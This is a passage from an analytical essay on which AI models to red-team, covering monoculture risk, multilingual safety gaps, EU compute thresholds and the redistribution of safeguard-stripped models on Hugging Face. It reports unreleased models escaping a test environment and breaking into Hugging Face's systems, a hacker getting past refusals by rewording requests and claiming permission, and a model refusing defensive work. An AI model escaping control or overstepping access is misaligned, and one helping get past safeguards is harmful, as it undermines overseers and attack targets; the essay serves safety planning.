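AI is similarly concentrated. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one of these models can affect all these sectors at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little research on how to predict or reduce such single points of failure.

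Sharing a model is risky even if the model is no less reliable than the alternatives. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI model that has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of hospitals affected that day is 0.1, whether they share one model or use ten independent ones. With independent models, though, an affected hospital can nearly always send patients to its neighbours, while with a shared model all ten hospitals are affected at once. If the damage grows with the square of the number of hospitals affected, the expected damage is 1 with the shared model (0.01 × 10²) and about 0.11 with independent ones.

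The same numbers are also a reason to guard the dominant model more closely. Halving the shared model's chance of failure prevents 0.5 units of damage. Halving the chance for one of the ten independent models prevents about 0.006 units, roughly 85 times less. If damage grew only in proportion to the number of hospitals affected, the difference would be tenfold. Monoculture therefore makes an hour of testing on the dominant model more valuable, as long as people keep depending on it.

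Testing a wider range of models does not necessarily lead people to use a wider range. Red-teaming twenty small models does not help hospitals that continue to rely on the large one. It helps if it gives them an alternative they trust enough to adopt, or at least to keep in reserve, which is a reason to test a few credible competitors rather than every available model.

Geer and colleagues themselves thought society could protect unique, valuable computers by concentrating skilled people around them. They worried more about the machines of ordinary users, who lack those skills. A dominant closed model is more like the valuable computers, since its developer can guard and correct it. A dominant open-weight model is more like Windows in 2003. When the Slammer worm struck that year, many users had not installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw it exploited, though the fix was six months old.

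One version of the monoculture argument does not depend on faults. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list.

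If two firms hire using the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second often gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent evaluator would often have had a different first choice, and that candidate may be better on average than the algorithm's second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. Testing the algorithm cannot remove this loss, because it comes from both firms using the same ranking.

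It is less clear how large the loss from monoculture can be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss for one hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hiring is very different from malware or self-harm, so the theorem is a better argument for buying a variety of models than for red-teaming a variety of them.

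When many institutions use similar systems, the same person can also get a bad result from all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If three employers' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, independent errors would lead all three to reject the same 0.1%. If all three in fact wrongly reject the same 1%, the measure is 10.

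Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data generally had more similar failures than systems trained on separate samples of similar data. Sharing a base model had mixed effects. When classifiers had to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on a shared base model. A shared base model therefore doesn't guarantee shared failures, and how the model is adapted affects how similar the failures are.

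Models from different companies can fail alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

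*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of that correlation arises because the study measures every error against the same outcome, so two forecasters who both give probabilities near 50% will miss in the same direction whatever they know.

A hospital that keeps a second model in reserve gets less protection from it if both models make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for layered defences, which rely on each layer failing under different conditions. But shared errors also help testers, because a flaw that experts find in a popular model is a good candidate for a quick check on all the others. Experts can therefore concentrate their slower search on popular models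 and still have the quick check run on many others.

### What popularity rankings miss

A simpler reason to spread effort is that if everyone tests the most popular models in their most common uses, some people will depend on systems that nobody has tested for the way they use them.

AI safety data and research cover languages very unevenly. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were in English only. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, searched for safety research on languages with little digital text and kept 50 studies out of about 1,500 search results. African languages had fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions. Datasets that cover many languages can also have gaps. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific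 Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either group of African languages they audited.

These gaps can affect what models do. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) put 75 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 to the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. At that rate, it would have given about seven in English, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, machines did the translating and marking, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the worst result. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, suggests that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45% to 65% of harmful requests in those languages, which is a much larger gap.

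The largest of these comparisons, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. It collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 configurations of closed models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

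Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali requests, but correcting for incomprehension changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. GPT models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. English results are therefore a poor guide to other languages, since they can either overstate or understate failure rates.

Much of this neglect is within popular models. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which gpt-oss-20b, the smaller version of gpt-oss-120b, gave Hausa speakers answers that called toxic local products safe for people. The remedy is to test a widely used model in Hausa, which spreads effort across languages rather than models. The case for testing more models is stronger when a regional developer fine-tunes a model for a new language, because another study in the review found that such fine-tuning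 can weaken safeguards even when all the training data is harmless.

A similar problem arises in specialist uses. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for robots that attend to patients. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. One version of GPT-3.5, once among the most widely used models, had a rate of 93.3%. A hospital that chose a robot's controller by its popularity, or by its safety as a chatbot, could end up with an unsafe one.

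The evidence on small developers' models is stronger on how many go unexamined than on how dangerous they are. *Safety Direction Adapter* counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models. After filtering them and scoring their documentation, it typically selected three or four derivatives of each base model for closer study, or around half a percent of the total. Popular models can be poorly documented too. Casper and colleagues reviewed technical reports from the ten developers whose 2025 open-weight models had the most downloads. Six described how they had filtered or selected training data, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages.

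### Whether thin testing finds anything

Opponents of spreading reply that if a budget is divided among thousands of models, each may get too little testing to reveal any faults. Suppose a model fails on one in every 100 harmful requests. A test of 20 requests will miss the fault 82% of the time, and a tester needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes all 20 requests could still fail on up to 14% of harmful requests.

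Fast automated testing partly answers this objection. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) ran 20 harmful requests on each of 14 model configurations, taking two to three minutes per configuration. At that speed, one machine could screen all the public models on Hugging Face in about fourteen years, and a hundred machines could do it in about seven weeks. Larger models would take longer, and many of the platform's models do not produce text. Still, screening this many models is practical, even though running a thorough agent test on every one is not.

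Such screening can also find large differences. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models on ten kinds of risk, using an automated platform from the company Aymara. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for the best model to 52.4% for the worst. The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Aymara has an interest in showing that its product works, but these gaps are too large for a small sample to explain.

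Cheap tests are least useful for judging whether a model can resist patient attackers. According to Onuoha and colleagues, developers have largely dealt with single-message attacks, but attacks spread over several messages still work. A test made up of twenty separate requests would miss these. Screening can therefore identify a model with no working safeguards, but passing is weak evidence that a model's safeguards would stop a determined person.

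Kim, Garg and colleagues found that an AI model marking another's answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. Marking refusals may be easier than marking facts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two human reviewers agreed with an AI judge on whether an answer was safe in 93% to 97% of cases across ten languages. But the reviewers relied on Google Translate for most of the languages, so both they and the judge could have missed some errors of meaning.

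Smaller languages are harder still. Developers of some guard models, which screen the requests and answers of other models, now claim to cover as many as 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the training data relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. These guard models are therefore likely to be weakest on harms that English speakers would not think to include, such as a dangerous local remedy. Native speakers have to write and mark at least some of the tests, which limits how much work automation can save.

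A failed test also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The maker of a small derivative model may have lost interest in it, and publishing a list of the worst models would help people who want to misuse a model find one. Hugging Face could send the results to the makers privately, and outside researchers could limit their work to the failing models that people use.

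## The case for choosing by capability or by control point

A ranking by number of users puts a model that only its developer can use at the bottom. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, recounts how unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Red-teaming the most popular models would have missed these models, and so would spreading effort evenly across all public ones.

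Supporters of the third view reject popularity as a guide. They would choose models by capability, or protect things other than models, such as the accounts used to copy models, the platforms that host them and the computer systems that attackers target.

### Severe harm and capable models

Almost any chatbot can write a scam message, but few can help an attacker find and exploit a new flaw in a widely used program. Severity in the harm formula therefore jumps when a model becomes capable enough to help with a more harmful task.

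Suppose a popular model has 100 million users and a newer, stronger one has a million. Everyday misuse of either causes one unit of harm a year for every 10,000 users, so the popular model causes 10,000 units a year and the stronger one causes 100. Only the stronger model could help someone cause a disaster worth 50 million units. If the yearly chance of that is one in 1,000, its expected harm is 50,100 units a year, about five times that of the popular model. If the chance is one in 10,000, its expected harm is 5,100 units, about half that of the popular model. The two models have equal expected harm when the chance is about one in 5,000. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so the choice between the two models depends heavily on judgement.

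Capability tests can replace some of that judgement with evidence. In September 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese open-weight model wrote working attack code for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. A planner can use results like these to decide which of two equally popular models needs red-teaming more.

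However, a cut-off that covers only the strongest models soon misses models capable enough for ordinary crime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a fairly unskilled hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Both models were among the strongest available when they came out in late 2025. By June 2026, Uren thought the hacker could have done the same with an open-weight model on a private computer.

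Some serious harms don't require much capability. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of them would undress a woman in a picture on a plain request. A planner who ranked models by their skill at hacking or biology would miss these tools.

### How the law selects models

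The European Union's AI Act selects models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Article 51*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so counts as posing systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider, usually its developer, then has to test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks such capabilities, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

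California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. The figures below come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Those for the two OpenAI models are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
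| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was stronger on most benchmarks, though it took less than a sixth as much computation to train. Training compute is therefore a poor measure of capability across different years. It also misses improvements made after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. With this extra computation, a model might need only 10^24 training operations to gain an ability that would take 10^26 if it answered straight away. *Beyond Training* still considers compute thresholds useful for a first screening, because they identify models that may be highly capable before anyone has tested them.

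European law takes popularity into account when the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission can do this if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria it must consider. Most concern the model itself, including its size, training data, benchmark results and access to tools, but two concern its users. One is the model's impact on the EU market, which is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no threshold.

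After a model passes 10,000 business users, the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it as a systemic risk. The count suits closed models better than open-weight ones. OpenAI knows which companies have registered for its API, but a company can run a redistributor's copy of a Qwen model without registering with Alibaba.

Derivatives almost always escape the heavier duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text), so fine-tuning this model on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 405 billion × 100 million, or about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. That is about 1/50,000 of the threshold.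 Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little computation, so the people who do it will hardly ever become providers. The rule spares thousands of harmless hobbyists paperwork, but it also puts most of the pressure of European law on the makers of base models.

The 10^25 presumption was still in force in September 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that the EU amended the Act earlier in 2026, mainly to address implementation problems such as missing technical standards, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for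 information*. More than 30 providers received one, 虎嗅网 reports, but far more accounts publish models on Hugging Face.

The level of the threshold is still disputed. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change, though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. As training budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models,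 including some no longer near the frontier. Raising it would focus the AI Office on fewer models but might also exempt some widely used ones.

In the United States, states have regulated frontier AI before Congress. California counts the compute used for retraining towards its 10^26 threshold, so a developer can cross it by continuing to train an existing model. New York has passed the RAISE Act, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law. All three states emphasize transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

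Government institutes make similar choices when they decide what to test. Britain's AISI initially chose models by training compute and expected accessibility, which prioritised capability but also accounted for how many people could use a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has tested Chinese models from DeepSeek as well as American ones. Few other organisations have the expertise to test for these risks, so it makes sense for the institutes to specialise in them. But their choices offer little guidance to a university group deciding which models to test for bad medical advice.

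### The accounts that copy models

A planner who wants to protect control points needs to know where one action would affect many models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. The company searched Hugging Face with English, Chinese and Japanese keywords and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages where accounts publish models and datasets, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. It then used GPT-5 to classify them and discarded 30% as irrelevant.

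Of the remaining 12,360 repositories, 3,471 held original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 held compressed redistributions, about 2.4 for every original. The rest were 547 merged models and 178 malicious datasets.

Mostly different accounts produce and redistribute models, with only 24% of producers doing both. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published just one. The 22 most active producers made only 31% of the originals. At least 1,011 accounts redistributed models, but three made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%.

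Deleting an original model does little because each copy contains a complete set of weights. The copies keep working, and other people can copy them again. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies on other accounts, so closing the producer's account would leave more than nine copies for every model deleted.

Redistributors look like better targets than producers. Deleting the copies made by the three largest redistributors would remove about 4,200 repositories, a third of everything 10a Labs found. Deleting all the originals made by the 22 busiest producers would remove about 1,100, less than a tenth. However, deleting the three largest redistributors' copies would leave nearly 4,000 made by others, more than one per original on average, and anyone could compress the originals again.

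These numbers measure supply rather than use. A repository with a million downloads counts the same as one with none, and two repositories may hold the same weights. 10a Labs did not check the classifier's decisions against human judgement, and it searched for models only on Hugging Face. The concentration among redistributors would remain even if a fair number of the classifications were wrong, but it does not show that the three accounts supply half of the models people run.

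10a Labs also found 1,643 programs that use such models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. The others, which included chatbots and document-processing tools, could have legitimate uses. The instructions for 43% of the programs mention a single model registry, a service that lets users install a model with one command. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

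Developers published about 30 such programs a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, when the registry was maturing and months before the number of new models without safeguards surged. This timing suggests, but does not establish, that ease of installation drives the growth more than the number of models available. If so, the registry may be a more important control point than any redistributor.

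### Whether the copies would come back

One of the three largest redistributors has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that other accounts still host copies of its models. It did not measure whether downloads of such models fell afterwards or whether other redistributors took over the work, so it is unclear how much removing a redistributor achieves.

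The largest redistributor would not be hard to replace. Much of the compression is automatic, and about a thousand other accounts already do it. Users who send it public requests could send them to someone else. The community can also grow quickly. After new software automated the removal of safeguards in late 2025, monthly output rose from about 89 original models to 338, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

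Police action against cybercrime offers a rough comparison. Operation Endgame, an international police campaign that began in 2024, has disrupted many services that sell or spread malicious software. Uren reports that one service disrupted in May 2024 was back by October, another returned in less than three months and a third in less than six. A fourth gained customers when its rivals went down, until police closed it too in November 2025. The closures still had lasting effects, because criminals had to rebuild their attacks around new suppliers and came to trust one another less. Police have also disrupted some services more than once.

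Removing redistributors could be much more effective if done repeatedly. Suppose that removing the biggest ones cuts the supply of copies by 52% and that the supply recovers steadily over six months. Doing this once a year would reduce the average supply by 13%. Doing it every three months, each time removing the accounts that were then the largest, would reduce it by 39%. A single purge would therefore achieve little, but a platform that kept checking could keep supply well below its former level. That would help only if users did not turn to other platforms, and some copies are already on other registries.

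Hobbyists may be easier to discourage than criminals who make their living from malware, but closing hobbyists' accounts would do more collateral damage. One of the three largest redistributors has a collection of more than 26,000 models, only a small share of them without safeguards, so a ban would also remove thousands of ordinary models. The platform could avoid this by deleting only the offending copies, but it would need a clear rule about which copies offend.

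### Hugging Face's moderation record

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In July 2026 the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. The policy does not clearly cover these models, because a model that answers every question is not necessarily designed for attacks.

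In early October, Hugging Face took down a model whose name advertised offensive cyber use. It left up the same creator's other unrestricted models, including another version of the same base model, and several models that other accounts described as built for offensive security. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one and left the others.

If the name prompted the removal, a creator can avoid the rule by choosing a blander name. Hugging Face could instead run quick automated tests on popular uploads, which would find models without safeguards regardless of their names. Stan reports that only 3% of the image tools had any moderation, so the platform also has more basic protections to add.

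A total ban would hurt some legitimate users. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks distributing such models freely creates obvious risks, but accepts that they help security professionals investigate flaws (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risks, particularly as nobody can recall a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, would like ways to customize a model without removing all its safeguards. Hugging Face could move towards this by limiting some models to users who identify themselves and explain their purpose, but it could not control existing copies.

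Any of these policies would give one company more power over what other people can publish. A developer who disagrees with the Commission about systemic risk can argue its case under a published law, which the Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret, whereas a hobbyist whose model Hugging Face removes may never learn why. Nvidia's purchase of the platform complicates this, because Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run models and so benefits when models are plentiful. Platform moderation would be easier to defend if Hugging Face published its criteria, gave reasons for removals and let people appeal. These safeguards would take staff time, but much less than having experts red-team every derivative.

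### Protecting the targets of an attack

Two models with relatively strong safeguards together flagged only ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions with the hacker in Uren's account. The hacker then reworded these requests and claimed to have permission for the work. Legitimate security testers make the same requests, so a model cannot distinguish testers from hackers without information about who is asking and why. Uren concludes that governments should rely less on safeguards and export bans and do more to secure public and private computer systems.

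In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a similar position on AI risks in general. They call societal resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

A repaired target resists an attack whichever model the attacker uses. Suppose an attacker can try ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of helping. The chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Making one of the ten perfectly safe lowers this only to 61%. If defenders instead repair half the computers the attacker might target, the chance of a successful attack on a randomly chosen one falls to 33%.

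The benefit is smaller if attackers can pick their victims. An attacker who scans the internet for any vulnerable computer will keep finding them until very few are left, just as someone refused by one chatbot can try another. Fixes then protect only the organisations that make them. Work on shared software avoids part of this problem because one fix can protect many organisations, though they still have to install it. In June 2026, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced a programme to improve the security of open-source software, which many organisations share.

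Developers can also give vetted defenders a strong model before attackers have anything comparable. How much this helps depends on how long the lead lasts. If defenders fix a third of the remaining flaws each month, 44% are left after two months and 9% after six. Uren notes that Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks, although it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Early access therefore works best if defenders are ready to start fixing flaws as soon as they receive the model.

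Vetting also leaves some defenders out. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that when an attacker got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help with the defence, and the company turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library is even less likely to be on a developer's list of vetted users. If developers choose the members themselves, they also decide who is protected first, and they may favour large customers.

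Securing every important computer system would cost far more than red-teaming every important model, and organisations that had no part in building AI would pay much of the bill. But they need to make many of these repairs anyway, because attackers can exploit the same flaws without AI. For other harms, there is much less to repair. Banks can delay suspicious payments and websites can remove abusive images, but no software update protects a distressed teenager from a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

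## How concentrated the use of open-weight models is

Each of the three views assumes something about how people use open-weight models, and the best evidence is in Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face published its latest report on those records, for Fall 2026, on 30 November. Users added about two million repositories of all kinds to the platform in the first ten months of the year, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary.

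In the platform's Summer report, which covers January to July 2026, 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*. The platform had 2.96 million repositories at the time, so the 1.5% is about 44,000 models. On average, each was downloaded roughly 8,000 times as often as a model outside the group.

The Summer report also found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, whereas the Spring report put the share at about half. New uploads alone can't explain the difference, because even if every model added since the earlier count had stayed below 200, the share would have risen only to about two thirds. The two reports therefore probably count downloads differently.

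### What people download most

Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. In 2026, models above 70 billion parameters accounted for 3%.

Many of the small models cannot hold a conversation. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. It is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. It doesn't generate text, so it cannot write malware or explain how to make a weapon. At least three of the twelve organisations with the most downloads publish only embedding models, according to the software vendor MoClaw. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that the most downloaded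 model was a classifier that detects sexually explicit images.

Much more capable models have far fewer downloads. GLM-5.3, a large model that Z.ai released in September 2026, was downloaded about 410,000 times in its first month, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. The embedding model gets that many downloads in under an hour and a half.

Likes on Hugging Face are also a poor guide to downloads. Only one of the 25 models most downloaded in 2026 was also among the 25 most liked. None of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Some of those 13 may be older. Laufer and colleagues point out that Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every existing model that date.

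A safety team that worked down the download list would therefore spend much of its budget on components with very high exposure and very low severity. A faulty classifier may still let abusive images through, and a biased embedding model may rank some job applicants too low, but a red team looking for dangerous advice would have nothing to test.

A model's size is only a rough guide to severity. According to Hugging Face's Spring report, developers widely use models with a few billion parameters for coding and reasoning. Small models dominate total downloads partly because there are so many of them. When the report compared leading models individually, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

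Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, avoid part of the problem by tracking only about 1,500 prominent language models and excluding embedding models and image generators. Even so, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three quarters of the downloads they counted. Their leaders in each size class, as of 23 May 2026, make a more useful shortlist than the platform's overall top 25:

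| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 million |

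Lambert and Brand also devised a score for new models, the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t).

D is the number of downloads model m has t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count at the same age among leading models in the same size class, b. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days but scored only 4.1 because small models often get many downloads. gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days.

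The first score is available a week after release, so a tester can spot a popular large model before its total is high. But a high early score may not last. MiniMax M2.1, from a Chinese developer, scored 4.2 after a week and 0.8 after 90 days.

### Concentration by model and by developer

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies who supplies the models that people download. It uses Hugging Face's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. Many of the paper's comparisons include only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

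The Spring report says the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, but it probably misquotes a result from Longpre and colleagues, who include all four people who wrote the Spring report. They give the same percentage for 2,875 models, which are all the models that were among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week of their study. If the Spring report is wrong, covering half of all downloads takes about fourteen times as many models as it suggests.

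Longpre and colleagues measured concentration in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares, Σ s_i². It is 1 when one supplier has the whole market and 0.1 when ten suppliers have a tenth each. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all suppliers, from 0 when their shares are equal to almost 1 when one has the whole market. If ten models out of a thousand split all downloads equally, the index is 0.1 but the Gini coefficient is 0.99. The index is more useful to a tester because dividing 1 by it gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

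Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads of open-weight models. Then Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, attracted thousands of hobbyists, who published their own versions. Developers outside the top 20 went from 20% of downloads to more than half, even though Longpre and colleagues credited downloads of a derivative to the developer of its base model. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

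Downloads are more concentrated when counted by the account that published the file than by individual model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten leading accounts had 53% of downloads, while the ten leading models had 13%. Calculated from these shares, the concentration index is about 0.05 for accounts, equivalent to some twenty accounts of equal size, and below 0.01 for models, equivalent to more than a hundred models of equal size. A tester could therefore reach the publishers of half the downloads by talking to a few organisations, but would have to examine many more models to cover the same share.

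The account lmstudio-community, which redistributes other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. Qwen's own account had 4.6%. Testing the most popular account's files would mostly mean testing compressed versions of those developers' models. Redistributors publish most of the versions for home computers because few of the ten largest model families offer official versions in GGUF, a popular file format for running models locally. People download GGUF versions of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month.

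### Families of models

A tester can also count families, each being a base model and everything people have built from it. Laufer and colleagues reconstructed these family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from it, five were fine-tunes and the rest were compressed copies. Only two of those 18 had derivatives of their own.

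Many large families are similarly shallow, with most derivatives made directly from one model, though a few chains run to nearly 40 generations. A derivative's description is about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have automatically generated text. Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than the base model, often only English.

The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, so the best time to test a base model is before its family starts growing quickly.

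Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict these curves with a formula that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tuned models t months after a base model's release is

c(t) = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter μ sets how soon growth peaks, σ sets how long it lasts, and λ sets the final number of models fine-tuned from a base model, e^λ − 1. That number is about 1,100 when λ = 7 and nearly 3,000 when λ = 8, so a small error in λ greatly changes the predicted total.

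The formula fitted most past curves well, but its forecasts could be far off. With the same method and 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Well over a year later, Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million, about a fiftieth of the forecast. Testers would do better to update their priorities often than to rely on an early prediction.

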